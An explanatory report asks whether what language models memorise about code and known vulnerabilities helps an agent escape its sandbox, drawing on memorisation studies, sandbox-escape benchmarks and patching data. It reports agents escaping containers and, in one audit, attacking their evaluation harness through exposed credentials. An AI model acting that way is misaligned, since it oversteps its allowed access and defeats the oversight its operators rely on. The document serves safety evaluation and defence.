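# Does what a language model remembers about code and known exploits help it attack the system it runs in?

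## What is memorised knowledge, and what is a model's own environment?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical values inside it, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of documents. Much of that collection can be software. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that source code made up 60% of the training data for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for programmers, and notes that published work often omits key facts about what such data contained. The public web also has descriptions of security flaws and programs that exploit them. Memorised knowledge is the part of this material that stays in the weights after training, which the model can use without looking anything up.

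Developers also use language models as agents, which work in repeated steps through tools such as a command line. An agent's own environment is everything it runs in or connects to: the sandbox (an isolated space meant to keep what happens inside from affecting anything outside), the host machine, the tools and the connected services. Engineers build much of this from public software, so an agent that tries to break out may already have memorised the source code of the programs that confine it and descriptions of their past flaws.

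### How an agent runs

A language model on its own can only output text. To run a command, it needs a second program, the harness, which passes the model its task, carries out the model's requests and often scores the result. Claude Code and OpenClaw are widely used harnesses. *SkVM* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, issues a tool call (such as a request to read a file), observes the result and reasons again, until the task is done.

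Definitions of "harness" vary. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines an "agent harness" as a program that supplies four things while the task runs: the loop itself, an interface to tools, management of the text the model has in view, and controls such as limits and checks. Under that definition, an evaluation harness does its work after the task. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation harness also provides the instructions and tools, runs the tasks and records every step. This report uses "harness" for both kinds of program, because an agent may be able to reach either one and the distinction matters little for a question about attacks.

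The model usually does not run in the place where its commands take effect. A typical case is Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect's main process handles the tool call, and only the resulting work, such as a shell command, runs in isolation. In a setup like this, "escape" means that an agent's commands take effect somewhere they should not, while the model's weights stay where they were.

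Developers often use a container as the sandbox. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes containers as a form of operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Each container has its own view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and what each program can access. A flaw in that kernel can let a process escape its container and reach the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. If the container runs inside a virtual machine, the same flaw gives an attacker control of only the virtual machine, and they would still have to escape it to reach the host.

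Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) nest these layers on purpose in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Their SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tests in which an agent tries to leave a container that runs inside a virtual machine. The agent succeeds if it submits a secret string from a file stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. Inspect runs outside both the container and the virtual machine. The agent has a command line from the start. Human attackers usually have to gain this access first, whereas developers deliberately give it to an agent because the agent needs it to do its job.

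An agent's environment can extend well past the host to anything the agent can reach over a network, such as databases, software repositories and scoring servers. UK AISI's guidance therefore treats network isolation, host isolation and limits on tools separately.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry is called a CVE and has its own number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. More loosely, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is a working method that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw.

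A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in software that may itself have no flaw, such as when an administrator gives a container full access to the host. The catalogue mostly leaves out misconfigurations. Under its rules, an insecure default should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. A model can still learn about dangerous settings from manuals and tutorials.

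NIST's *zero day attack* defines the term as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. "Zero-day" also names the flaw itself, as long as the software's maker does not know of it. Once the flaw is public, it is a known vulnerability. TechTarget's *What is a zero-day (computer)?* notes that people also call this an N-day or one-day.

A flaw in curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, went through all these stages in a few weeks. Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, discovered an error in how the library handled cookies. The flaw was a zero-day until the curl project received the report on 11 August 2025. The project reserved a CVE number five days later. The flaw became a known vulnerability on 10 September, when the project released a corrected version, 8.16.0, and a public advisory. The advisory, curl's *Out of bounds read for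 cookie path* (2025), rated the severity as low and reported no known attacks. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9086 curl* (2025) records that Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, had the fix in its own package by 20 September.

Fedora added the fix to its existing package instead of moving to 8.16.0. The package kept the version number 8.11.1, so anyone who compared that number with the advisory would have mistaken the repaired software for vulnerable software. The list of affected versions also changed. The original advisory listed every version from 7.31.0 to 8.15.0, but in the CVE Program's record, also titled *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025) and last updated on 15 September 2026, the affected versions begin at 8.13.0. A model that had learned the original advisory perfectly would now be wrong about many older versions.

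Whether a model could have learned about the curl advisory depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, just before the advisory appeared. The faulty code was already public by then, and the model may well have trained on it. A model can therefore remember a program without its training data including any report of the flaw. Newer models have later cutoffs, but there is always a gap between the cutoff and the model's use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, and the gap grows as people continue to use the model.

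### Where an attacker's information comes from

Suppose an agent has to establish whether the copy of curl in its sandbox contains this flaw. It might recall the advisory from training, which is memorised knowledge, or find it on the web or in a file, which is retrieved knowledge. It can inspect the system to see which package is installed and what permissions it has. This is observed knowledge, which the agent can't get from reading beforehand. Knowledge is newly worked out if the agent finds the error itself by studying the code, as Big Sleep did when there was nothing yet to look up.

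Real attacks mix these sources. An agent reads a version number, remembers that this version had a problem, looks up the details and then works out how to adapt a published method to the machine it is attacking. Experimenters who want to isolate memory have to block the other sources, which is difficult. Marchand and colleagues gave their agents no search tool and did not tell them which weakness each test contained. But the containers were connected to the internet, so the agents could still have looked things up, though less conveniently. Any realistic test also has to let the agent examine its sandbox, because it could not attack the sandbox otherwise.

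### Which parts of an environment training data can contain

Public open-source components are the most exposed part of a model's environment. The Linux kernel, the programs that start and confine containers, and libraries such as curl all have public code and a public history of flaws. Every task in SandboxEscapeBench uses a documented class of vulnerability with a known exploit, so training data can contain both the target and the attack. What a model remembers about one component can also apply to closed-source products that include it. The industrial manufacturer Siemens lists some of its network equipment as affected by the curl flaw, and the CVE rules give products that share the vulnerable code the same entry.

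Test harnesses and benchmarks can be public too. Inspect's core code alone has more than 240 contributors, by UK AISI's count, and the institute has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. A model trained on that code might have learned a fair amount about how its evaluators build their sandboxes. Publishing the tests also risks contamination, where a test's questions or answers end up in the training data of the model under test. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says the institute has kept one test set private, partly to protect the integrity of its evaluations.

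A company's internal tools should be absent from training data unless someone leaks them or the company trains its models on its own code. Their flaws are generally not in the public CVE catalogue either, because the CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. But private programs usually include public libraries, and what a model remembers about those libraries still applies.

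Live state is whatever is true of a system now, including its passwords and keys, its current settings, and the services running on it. Most of it is created after the model is trained, so an agent has to observe it. Defaults are the exception, because a default password is both live state and published text. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes, two of which used the virtual machine's default login credentials. An agent that tries a default password may be remembering it or guessing it, and an observer can't tell which from the attempt alone.

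### What it means for memory to help

Memorised knowledge meaningfully aids an attack if it raises the chance of success. The measure is a difference:

$$\text{aid} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{with the memory}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{without the memory})$$

Tools, time and access must be the same on both sides. The idea comes from research on memorisation in general. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a training document *x* as

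$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

where *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is a model trained on it, and *M* is that model's accuracy in predicting the text of *x*. The left-hand average runs over models that saw the document, the right-hand one over models that did not. To estimate it they trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, every model on a random quarter of the documents. One news announcement in capital letters scored about 0.65, so having seen it raised accuracy by some 65 percentage points. A stock-options notice written from a template scored under 0.04, because its many near-copies taught the models almost everything in it.

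That last result matters for security because a famous vulnerability appears in advisories, blog posts, news stories and copied code, so deleting one page would hardly change what a model knows about it. "The memory" in the definition of aid therefore has to mean everything in the training data about a given flaw or exploit.

Nobody can observe the same model both with and without its memory, so *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats memorisation as a causal effect that researchers have to estimate. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained alike except for the random half of the data each one saw, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. For the largest models, even one extra training run is very expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Djiré and colleagues measure how much performance drops when they slightly alter an input that the model has probably seen. They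 acknowledge that a large drop can also mean the model never understood that kind of problem.

How much the memory helps depends on whether the agent can search the web and how many attempts it gets. With web search, a model without the memory can look the flaw up, so the difference shrinks. Suppose an agent escapes in 10% of attempts with the memory and 5% without. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of escaping at least once is about 65% with the memory and 40% without. Over a hundred, it almost certainly escapes either way, so the difference nearly vanishes. Small samples hide such effects. SandboxEscapeBench runs each task five times, so one more success moves the rate by 20 points.

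Reciting a CVE's number and description does not show that a model's memory helps it attack the system it runs in. The remembered flaw may be absent from that system, or the exploit may need conditions that do not hold there. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run, which includes whatever the model wrote, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A recited CVE is only part of the transcript. Even a successful escape that began with a recited CVE does not show that the memory helped, since the same model might have found the weakness by inspecting the system. Djiré and colleagues warn that in defensive work, too, a model that has memorised known vulnerabilities without understanding them can inspire false confidence.

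General skill should be treated separately from memorised knowledge. A model trained on thousands of exploits also learns general lessons, such as how memory errors tend to arise or which settings to check. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) shows why the two are hard to tell apart, using a training example that asks for 2 to the power of 100. A model might answer correctly because it stored the answer or because it can multiply. Zhang and colleagues borrow psychology's distinction between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general facts. Their with-and-without comparison isolates episodic memory, because both groups of models learn the general facts from the rest of the data, so that knowledge cancels out in the comparison.

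Skill cancels out of the comparison only if the removal is narrow. If only one exploit is removed from the training data, both models still have the skill. Removing every published kernel exploit also removes much of the material that teaches a model how attacks on kernels work, so the measured difference mixes memory with skill. Measuring memory of a known exploit in the strict sense requires the narrow removal, but a developer deciding what to filter out of training data has good reason to want the broad one.

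## How much code and vulnerability detail do models remember?

Training a large model twice, with and without a given document, costs too much in most cases, so researchers usually test memory more directly. They take a passage that they know was in the training data, give the model the first part and check whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave this test a definition that later work on code adopted. A text *s* is extractable from a model *f* if some prefix *p* comes directly before it in the training data *D*, and the model continues *p* with exactly *s*:

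$$p \,\|\, s \in D \quad \text{and} \quad f(p) = s$$

They measured prefix length in tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text. The model always output its most probable next token, so chance played no part. The continuation was 50 tokens long, about 25 words on average, and every token had to match.

### What makes a passage stick

Carlini and colleagues ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, trained on the Pile, which is 825 GB of books, web pages, open-source code and other text. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The models often reproduced passages that occurred hundreds of times in the Pile, but rarely those that occurred only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a short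 prompt can miss much of what a model has stored.

Those percentages come from a sample chosen to over-represent repeated passages. The researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. To check that the models were remembering rather than guessing well, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

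The software around an agent often meets these conditions. Programmers copy popular libraries into many projects, which supplies the repetition, and an agent that opens a source file gives itself a long prompt. But with the file open, the agent hardly needs to remember its contents. Memory is more useful for information the file leaves out, such as a later fix or a warning about one of its functions.

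Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, applied the same approach to code models. They collected Python passages from files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 that one model in the CodeGen family could complete. They then shortened the prompts and tried other models. The largest CodeGen model they tested, with 16 billion weights, reproduced 47% of the passages. A related model had already memorised all of them, so 47% is a poor estimate of how much of all code a model retains. The code models memorised less than models trained on ordinary language, and they reproduced lookup tables and similar stores of data more often than regular code. This could matter to an attacker because programs often keep their default settings in such tables.

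### Memory of what code does

Tests for word-for-word copying miss cases where a model has learned what a piece of code does but writes it differently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) looks for these cases by comparing the same model before and after a round of training on certain code. Each version had to complete a function (a named block of code that does one job) from its opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and both versions' attempts on about ten inputs and compared the results.

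A function counted as functionally memorised if the later model's attempt behaved like the original on at least 80% of inputs, the earlier model's attempt did not, and the later model's code differed too much from the original for a standard similarity check to detect the match. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model reproduced that logic in a completely reorganised form, while the earlier model produced something unrelated.

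Across four open models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this standard. The models reproduced another 0.3% to 1.0% nearly word for word. The highest rates were for C and Rust in OLMo-3-32B, which has 32 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight model in the same family memorized less.

These rates could be too low as a measure of total memory because the earlier model had already seen some of the same code, and the comparison leaves out whatever it remembered from that. They could also be too high, since the extra training may have made the later model a better programmer, and some matches may reflect skill rather than memory.

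Repetition mattered here too, but mainly repetition of the idea rather than the exact text. In the Python results, functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in new words had an average of 83 near-equivalents elsewhere in the training data, compared with about 14 for functions it did not reproduce. If this result carries over to the many accounts of a famous vulnerability, a model could remember how an exploit for it works without being able to recite any of those accounts.

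### Memory of particular projects

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run these tests properly on the leading models. Much of the evidence about those models comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task contains an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) and the project's repository (all its files) as it stood before the fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand. The issues, code and fixes are all public, as security advisories and patches usually are, so the benchmark is a reasonable guide to what models remember about well-known software.

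Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the text of an issue. Each model had to give the exact full path of a file that the fix had changed. The repositories had about 760 Python files on average. OpenAI's o3 answered correctly on 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Some issues revealed the answer by mentioning a path, so the researchers also scored the issues without paths separately. They tested three other sets: more tasks from the full SWE-bench, 217 mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The table shows the results for three of the models, with scores for the issues without paths in brackets.

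| Source of the issues | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% (70%) | 73% (66%) | 63% (56%) |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% (63%) | 71% (65%) | 57% (50%) |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% (50%) | 56% (47%) | 43% (32%) |
| Other popular projects | 55% (47%) | 56% (42%) | 47% (35%) |

The paper's abstract puts the best score outside the benchmark's projects at 53%, slightly below the 56% in its own chart.

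Liang and colleagues think these results show both memory of particular tasks and a more general bias towards the 12 projects. The evidence for memory of particular tasks is better. If the models knew the 12 projects unusually well, they should have done better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from elsewhere, but the ten models averaged about 50% on both sets. The drop in scores from Verified to the newer issues looks more like the loss of memorised answers, unless the newer issues were also harder.

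Even the 50% accuracy requires a good deal of memory. A model that knew nothing about PyTorch's layout could hardly name the right path half the time, even with hints from file-naming conventions and a clear issue. An agent would probably have this kind of general familiarity with most of the public software in its sandbox.

In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again. They scored each answer by the share of its five-token sequences that also appeared in the real code. Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects. In a third test, the researchers gave the models only the code just before each change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of those changes may be short enough for a good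 programmer to guess, and this test had no comparison set from outside the benchmark.

### Can models recite the fixes?

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more thorough search for memorised answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the real fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between them. A judge model rated how much new information the questioned models produced, and where the evidence of memorisation was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to them.

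All three models could sometimes reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task, though OpenAI did not publish how often. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to produce the corrected rule for valid usernames in Django, a widely used web framework, along with the right file and line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code exactly.

GPT-5.2 recalled the fix for another Django bug almost correctly. OpenAI calls the answer the exact fix, and the added condition, which stops if the username or password is missing, does match the original. But the model put it in the wrong place. The real fix looks for the username in a second location before checking whether it is missing. The recalled version checks first, so it would reject a user whose name was only in the second location. The model did label its answer as approximate and from memory.

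Memory also affected results on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, some of them because the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one, the tests expected a setting with a particular name. The model's written reasoning included that name and, with some uncertainty, about the right version of Django, so a vague memory of the release notes was enough to solve the task.

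*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such recall is. Human experts gradually revealed each issue to a model and noted when it supplied correct details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested did this for more than 65% of the Verified tasks. That figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model might work out from general familiarity with the project. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled part of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain by such familiarity.

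Chen and colleagues then measured how much this familiarity helped a working agent. They disguised each project by changing its names and file paths, reordering its code and rewriting the part near the bug, while keeping the program's behaviour the same. They also reworded the issue. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, went from 46.8% to 35.6%. Changing the names lowered success rates the most, and rewording the issue had very little effect.

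The agents also took many more actions on the disguised projects. The two models that the researchers analysed in detail used more than 80% of the extra actions to find the relevant code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same fix both times. Remembering the repository had shortened the agent's search but was not necessary for solving the task.

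Strange names might also confuse a model that had never seen the project. To test this, the researchers tried the disguise on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's success rate was 17.27% with or without it. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have meant just four or five fewer tasks solved, and chance could easily mask a difference that small.

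A memorised fix also fails if the model applies it to the wrong code. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a one-line repair that belonged in a function for time-zone names. The model attributed the bug to a neighbouring function, and the repair failed.

### Recall of CVE entries

Like a SWE-bench task identifier, a CVE number is a short label that appears beside the same facts on many web pages. Gemini's answer about Django suggests that a model can sometimes recall the details from the label alone. But neither OpenAI nor the two research teams asked models about CVE numbers, so their results don't show how often a model matches a number to the right product, version and flaw, or how often it invents an answer.

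A fair test would have to score those parts separately. The product should be the easiest to remember, because nearly every account of a flaw names it. Fewer accounts list the affected versions, and the list can change, as it did for the curl flaw. The test would also need some vulnerability numbers that do not exist and some from after the model's knowledge cutoff, to measure how often the model makes up a product and a flaw.

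The file-naming test shows roughly what happens when a model only partly remembers a fact, because its prompt required an answer every time. The best model, o3, named the wrong file for 24% of the Verified issues and 45% of the issues from other popular projects. Some of the wrong answers were probably real files, so the model probably invented files less often than these rates suggest. A model asked what a CVE number refers to could make the same kind of mistake. If repetition matters as much as Carlini and colleagues found, the model would make more mistakes about obscure entries than about famous ones.

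A model can also know what a flaw looks like without being able to tell whether a given copy of the software still has it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five open models to detect vulnerable code. After ordinary training on examples, the models scored well at telling vulnerable code from unrelated harmless code, but much worse at telling it from the patched version of the same function. They wrongly flagged many patched functions as vulnerable. Training them to reason step by step reduced these errors but made them miss more real vulnerabilities. An agent that recognises a well-known function from its surroundings could make the same mistake and attack a flaw that has already been patched.

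### Knowing about an attack and carrying it out

Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security tools vendor ProjectDiscovery, studied how agents use the knowledge they have by having them attack 54 deliberately vulnerable websites without source code or hints. He tested Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and four open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4). The figures need some caution because they come from a vendor and the supporting data is in a conference talk, not the published summary.

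In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar reports reading 54 agent failures by hand. In 46 of them, the agent attacked the right weakness but could not complete the attack, and in only one did the agent fail to find the weakness. One agent named the relevant CVE and the technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time. Another worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because of a formatting mistake in a single request. A third read the correct host name in a settings file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong host.

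Koyalwar concludes that the main obstacle is putting knowledge into practice. The audit doesn't show why the agents fell short. They may have lacked the skill, or they may have had it and failed to use it in that run. Two ways of measuring the split between these explanations gave answers that differed by a factor of about five. The websites were also not too hard for current models, since the open models together solved 52 of the 54. Missing knowledge might be a bigger obstacle on harder targets.

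Most of the knowledge in these runs was general, closer to skill than to memory of a particular exploit. The agents usually recognised a type of weakness from the way a page behaved and tried to exploit it immediately, without a systematic search. The clearest exception is the agent that named a CVE. Koyalwar argues that the models were not recalling solutions, partly because each website generated a new secret string every time it started. This stops a model from reciting an old string, but the model could still remember a published solution if its training data contained one.

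Some of the agents also attacked the harness. In every such case Koyalwar found, the model had first decided that the harness was part of the challenge, and this happened most often when the challenge had no solution. The agents got in through the environment, the network or the file system. In the examples the audit describes, they used what they found there, such as an exposed credential or a control program that accepted their commands. None of these examples depends on remembering the harness's source code.

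### A developer's private code

All these measurements concern code that was public or came from published training data. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on its own internal code and infrastructure. They also cannot run the prefix test, because it requires the original text, so the developer would have to do any measurement.

Meeus and colleagues chose functions whose logic an owner would want to protect, such as fixed business rules. After a further round of training, the models could reproduce a few per cent of them at most. Models would probably remember internal code that exists in many similar versions, as deployment scripts often do, better than a function that appears once. The result is only a rough guide to what a developer might find, because it comes from open models, and a model trained repeatedly on the developer's own repositories could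 reproduce much more.

Private code can also get into training data through users' coding sessions. Meeus and colleagues note that developers increasingly collect training data from these sessions. When an agent reads an internal repository, it gains observed knowledge that a later session with the same model starts without. If the developer trains its next model on a record of the first session, some of the repository's code may become memorised knowledge in that model.

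An agent with access to the repository can read the files, so memory of private code would matter most to an agent without access, such as one in a sandbox built from internal tools. If the results for disguised projects carry over, an agent that remembers nothing about those tools would need more time to navigate them but would not necessarily fail.

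## What else does a remembered exploit need before it works?

An exploit that a model remembers perfectly can still fail. The system has to run an affected, unpatched version of the vulnerable component, the agent has to be able to reach that component, and the settings have to permit the attack. The exploit also has to work on that particular build (the exact compiled copy of the software), get past any defences and avoid crashing the system. The table shows what the agent can learn about these conditions from each source of knowledge.

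| Condition | Memory | Lookup | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component present and reachable | Typical set-ups | Public documentation | What is installed and running |
| Version in the vulnerable range | The range, perhaps out of date | The current range | The installed version |
| No patch applied | Fixes from before the cutoff | The supplier's own advisories | The installed code |
| Settings allow the attack | Defaults | Defaults | Actual settings, if readable |
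| Exploit fits the build | The published exploit | Variants for other builds | The exact build |
| Defences do not stop it | Common defences | Newer defences | Some defences, others only when they block an attempt |
| Attempt does not crash the system | The exploit's reputation | Reports from other users | The result of trying |

### What the agent has to find out

Installed software often contains vulnerable code that never runs. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) ran a vulnerability scanner on 30 open-source projects, including the OpenClaw harness. The scanner matched component versions against public databases and reported 6,138 CVEs. For 43.3% of these, the researchers found no path from the program's entry points to the vulnerable code. The lists of components were also unreliable. GitHub's list for OpenClaw included 23 variants of one tool for different types of computer,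 but a real installation contained only one.

In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) checked a set of scanner alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false alarms, mainly because the application never called the vulnerable code. A model that matches version numbers to remembered CVEs works much like these scanners and would probably raise similar false alarms.

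Both studies looked at what the application itself can trigger. An agent with a command line can also start installed programs directly, so it can reach code that the application never uses. Reaching vulnerable code helps the agent escape only if that code has privileges the agent lacks, as the kernel does.

Version numbers are easy to read but can mislead, as the repaired curl package's did. Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* says that software suppliers commonly copy fixes into older versions this way, which is called backporting. Red Hat repaired PHP 5.3, an old version of a programming language, after the PHP project stopped supporting it.

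Inspecting the installed code can show whether a flaw has been fixed. Podder and colleagues' tool finds the published fix, then searches the installed files for the lines that the fix removed or added. An agent could do the same with a fix it remembered or looked up, if it could read the installed source code.

*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) shows the effect of favourable settings. It describes a group of agents that build small applications around real vulnerable packages and then attack them, using advisories and other retrieved material. The applications have no login or firewall, and some deliberately leave directories writable. The attacking agent triggered the flaw in 96.5% of the 424 applications that ran, but took full control of only 7.8%. Shaikh cautions that these results do not measure success against a well-protected system.

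Real attackers also seem to prefer flaws with few preconditions. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), 34 of them required no login or user action.

Whether an exploit fits the build matters most for exploits that corrupt a program's memory, because they often depend on exactly where the program keeps its data. An exploit for a missing permission check usually transfers more easily. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, using a virtual machine with the exact vulnerable build. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws but gained full control with only eight. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and never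 gained control. So even if they remembered where a flaw was, most of these models would still have the hardest work to do.

Defences can stop an attack even when the exploit works. In 2026 the security company GreyNoise investigated an AI-assisted campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the attacker compromised systems at 395 organisations but gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12, though it may not have tried at all 395. A web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, blocked at least one attempt.

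A crash can end the attack. An agent that crashes the kernel its own container runs on stops its own tools and may alert the operator. Xiao and colleagues counted a crash as progress because it showed that the agent had reached the flaw, but their agent could try again on the test machine after a crash.

An agent that remembers many flaws must also decide which one to try. Published severity scores are a poor guide. When Podder and colleagues ranked each project's CVEs by severity, the first exploitable one appeared at position 16.9 on average. When they used their tool, which also inspected the installed code, the average was 3.4. The comparison favours the tool if its own evidence helped decide which flaws counted as exploitable, but it makes sense that inspection would help.

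### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent remembers one exploit that would let it escape its sandbox. Its chance of success is the product of the chances that each condition *C* holds, given that all the earlier ones do:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{7} P(C_i \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

The probabilities below are invented. One set is for a neglected system and the other is for a system that gets regular updates. They differ between the two systems only in the two rows that updates directly affect.

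| Condition, given the ones above it | Neglected | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Component present and reachable | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Version in the vulnerable range | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| No patch applied | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Settings allow the attack | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit fits the build | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defences do not stop it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attempt does not crash the system | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **All seven** | **7.3%** | **0.23%** |

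The exploit is about 30 times as likely to work on the neglected system, even though the agent remembers it equally well in both cases.

The agent can't make a missing flaw appear by inspecting the system. The first four conditions are facts about the system, and together they hold 22.7% of the time on the neglected system and 0.72% on the patched one, so this exploit can't succeed more often than that. But if inspection lets the agent identify the build and adapt the exploit to it, the chance of a fit might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The success rate would then rise to 13.1% on the neglected system and 0.41% on the patched one.

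Retries help when an attempt fails by chance. If a crash only stops a service that restarts by itself, the agent might get five attempts, each with an independent 80% chance of avoiding a crash. At least one attempt will almost certainly avoid a crash, so the chance of success rises to 16.3% on the neglected system and 0.52% on the patched one. By inspecting the system, the agent can also learn when to give up on this exploit and try another, which could help more than any number of retries.

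The five attempts are not independent, because if the flaw is absent on the first attempt, it will be absent on the fifth. Treating them as independent, with the original 7.3% chance of success per attempt, would give a 31% chance of at least one success, which is more than the 22.7% limit.

The same problem arises when an agent remembers several exploits. Suppose it remembers 20, each for a different component, and the patched system has a 0.72% chance of meeting the conditions for each one. If these chances were independent, at least one exploit would have a usable target about 13% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a single update can repair many components at once. An administrator who never installs updates may also leave unsafe settings in place and ignore alarms, so the table probably understates how easy the neglected system is to attack.

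### Cutoffs and patches

A model can't remember a flaw disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, so defenders have had at least the time between the cutoff and the attack to patch any disclosed flaw it remembers. For Claude Fable 5.1, which has a June 2026 cutoff, that gap was already two to three months at release.

Many organisations take longer than that. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. So on its release day, Claude Fable 5.1 might have remembered some flaws that about half of the affected organisations had not fixed. But training data tends to contain the fewest accounts of the newest flaws, so the model is less likely to remember their details. Careful administrators have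 usually patched a flaw by the time it has been written about enough for a model to know it well.

Other surveys report different delays, partly because they measure from different starting points and cover different organisations. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that Verizon found the median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. Verizon's study covered more than 13,000 organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

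*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for that study. In 2025, 35% of vulnerable installations were still unfixed 28 days after the government listed the flaw. About 9%, or 47 million, showed no sign of being fixed. Specific remembered exploits should be most useful against systems like these.

The security-testing company Synack reported that the average time to repair a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But Synack's customers pay for regular testing, so they may patch faster than most.

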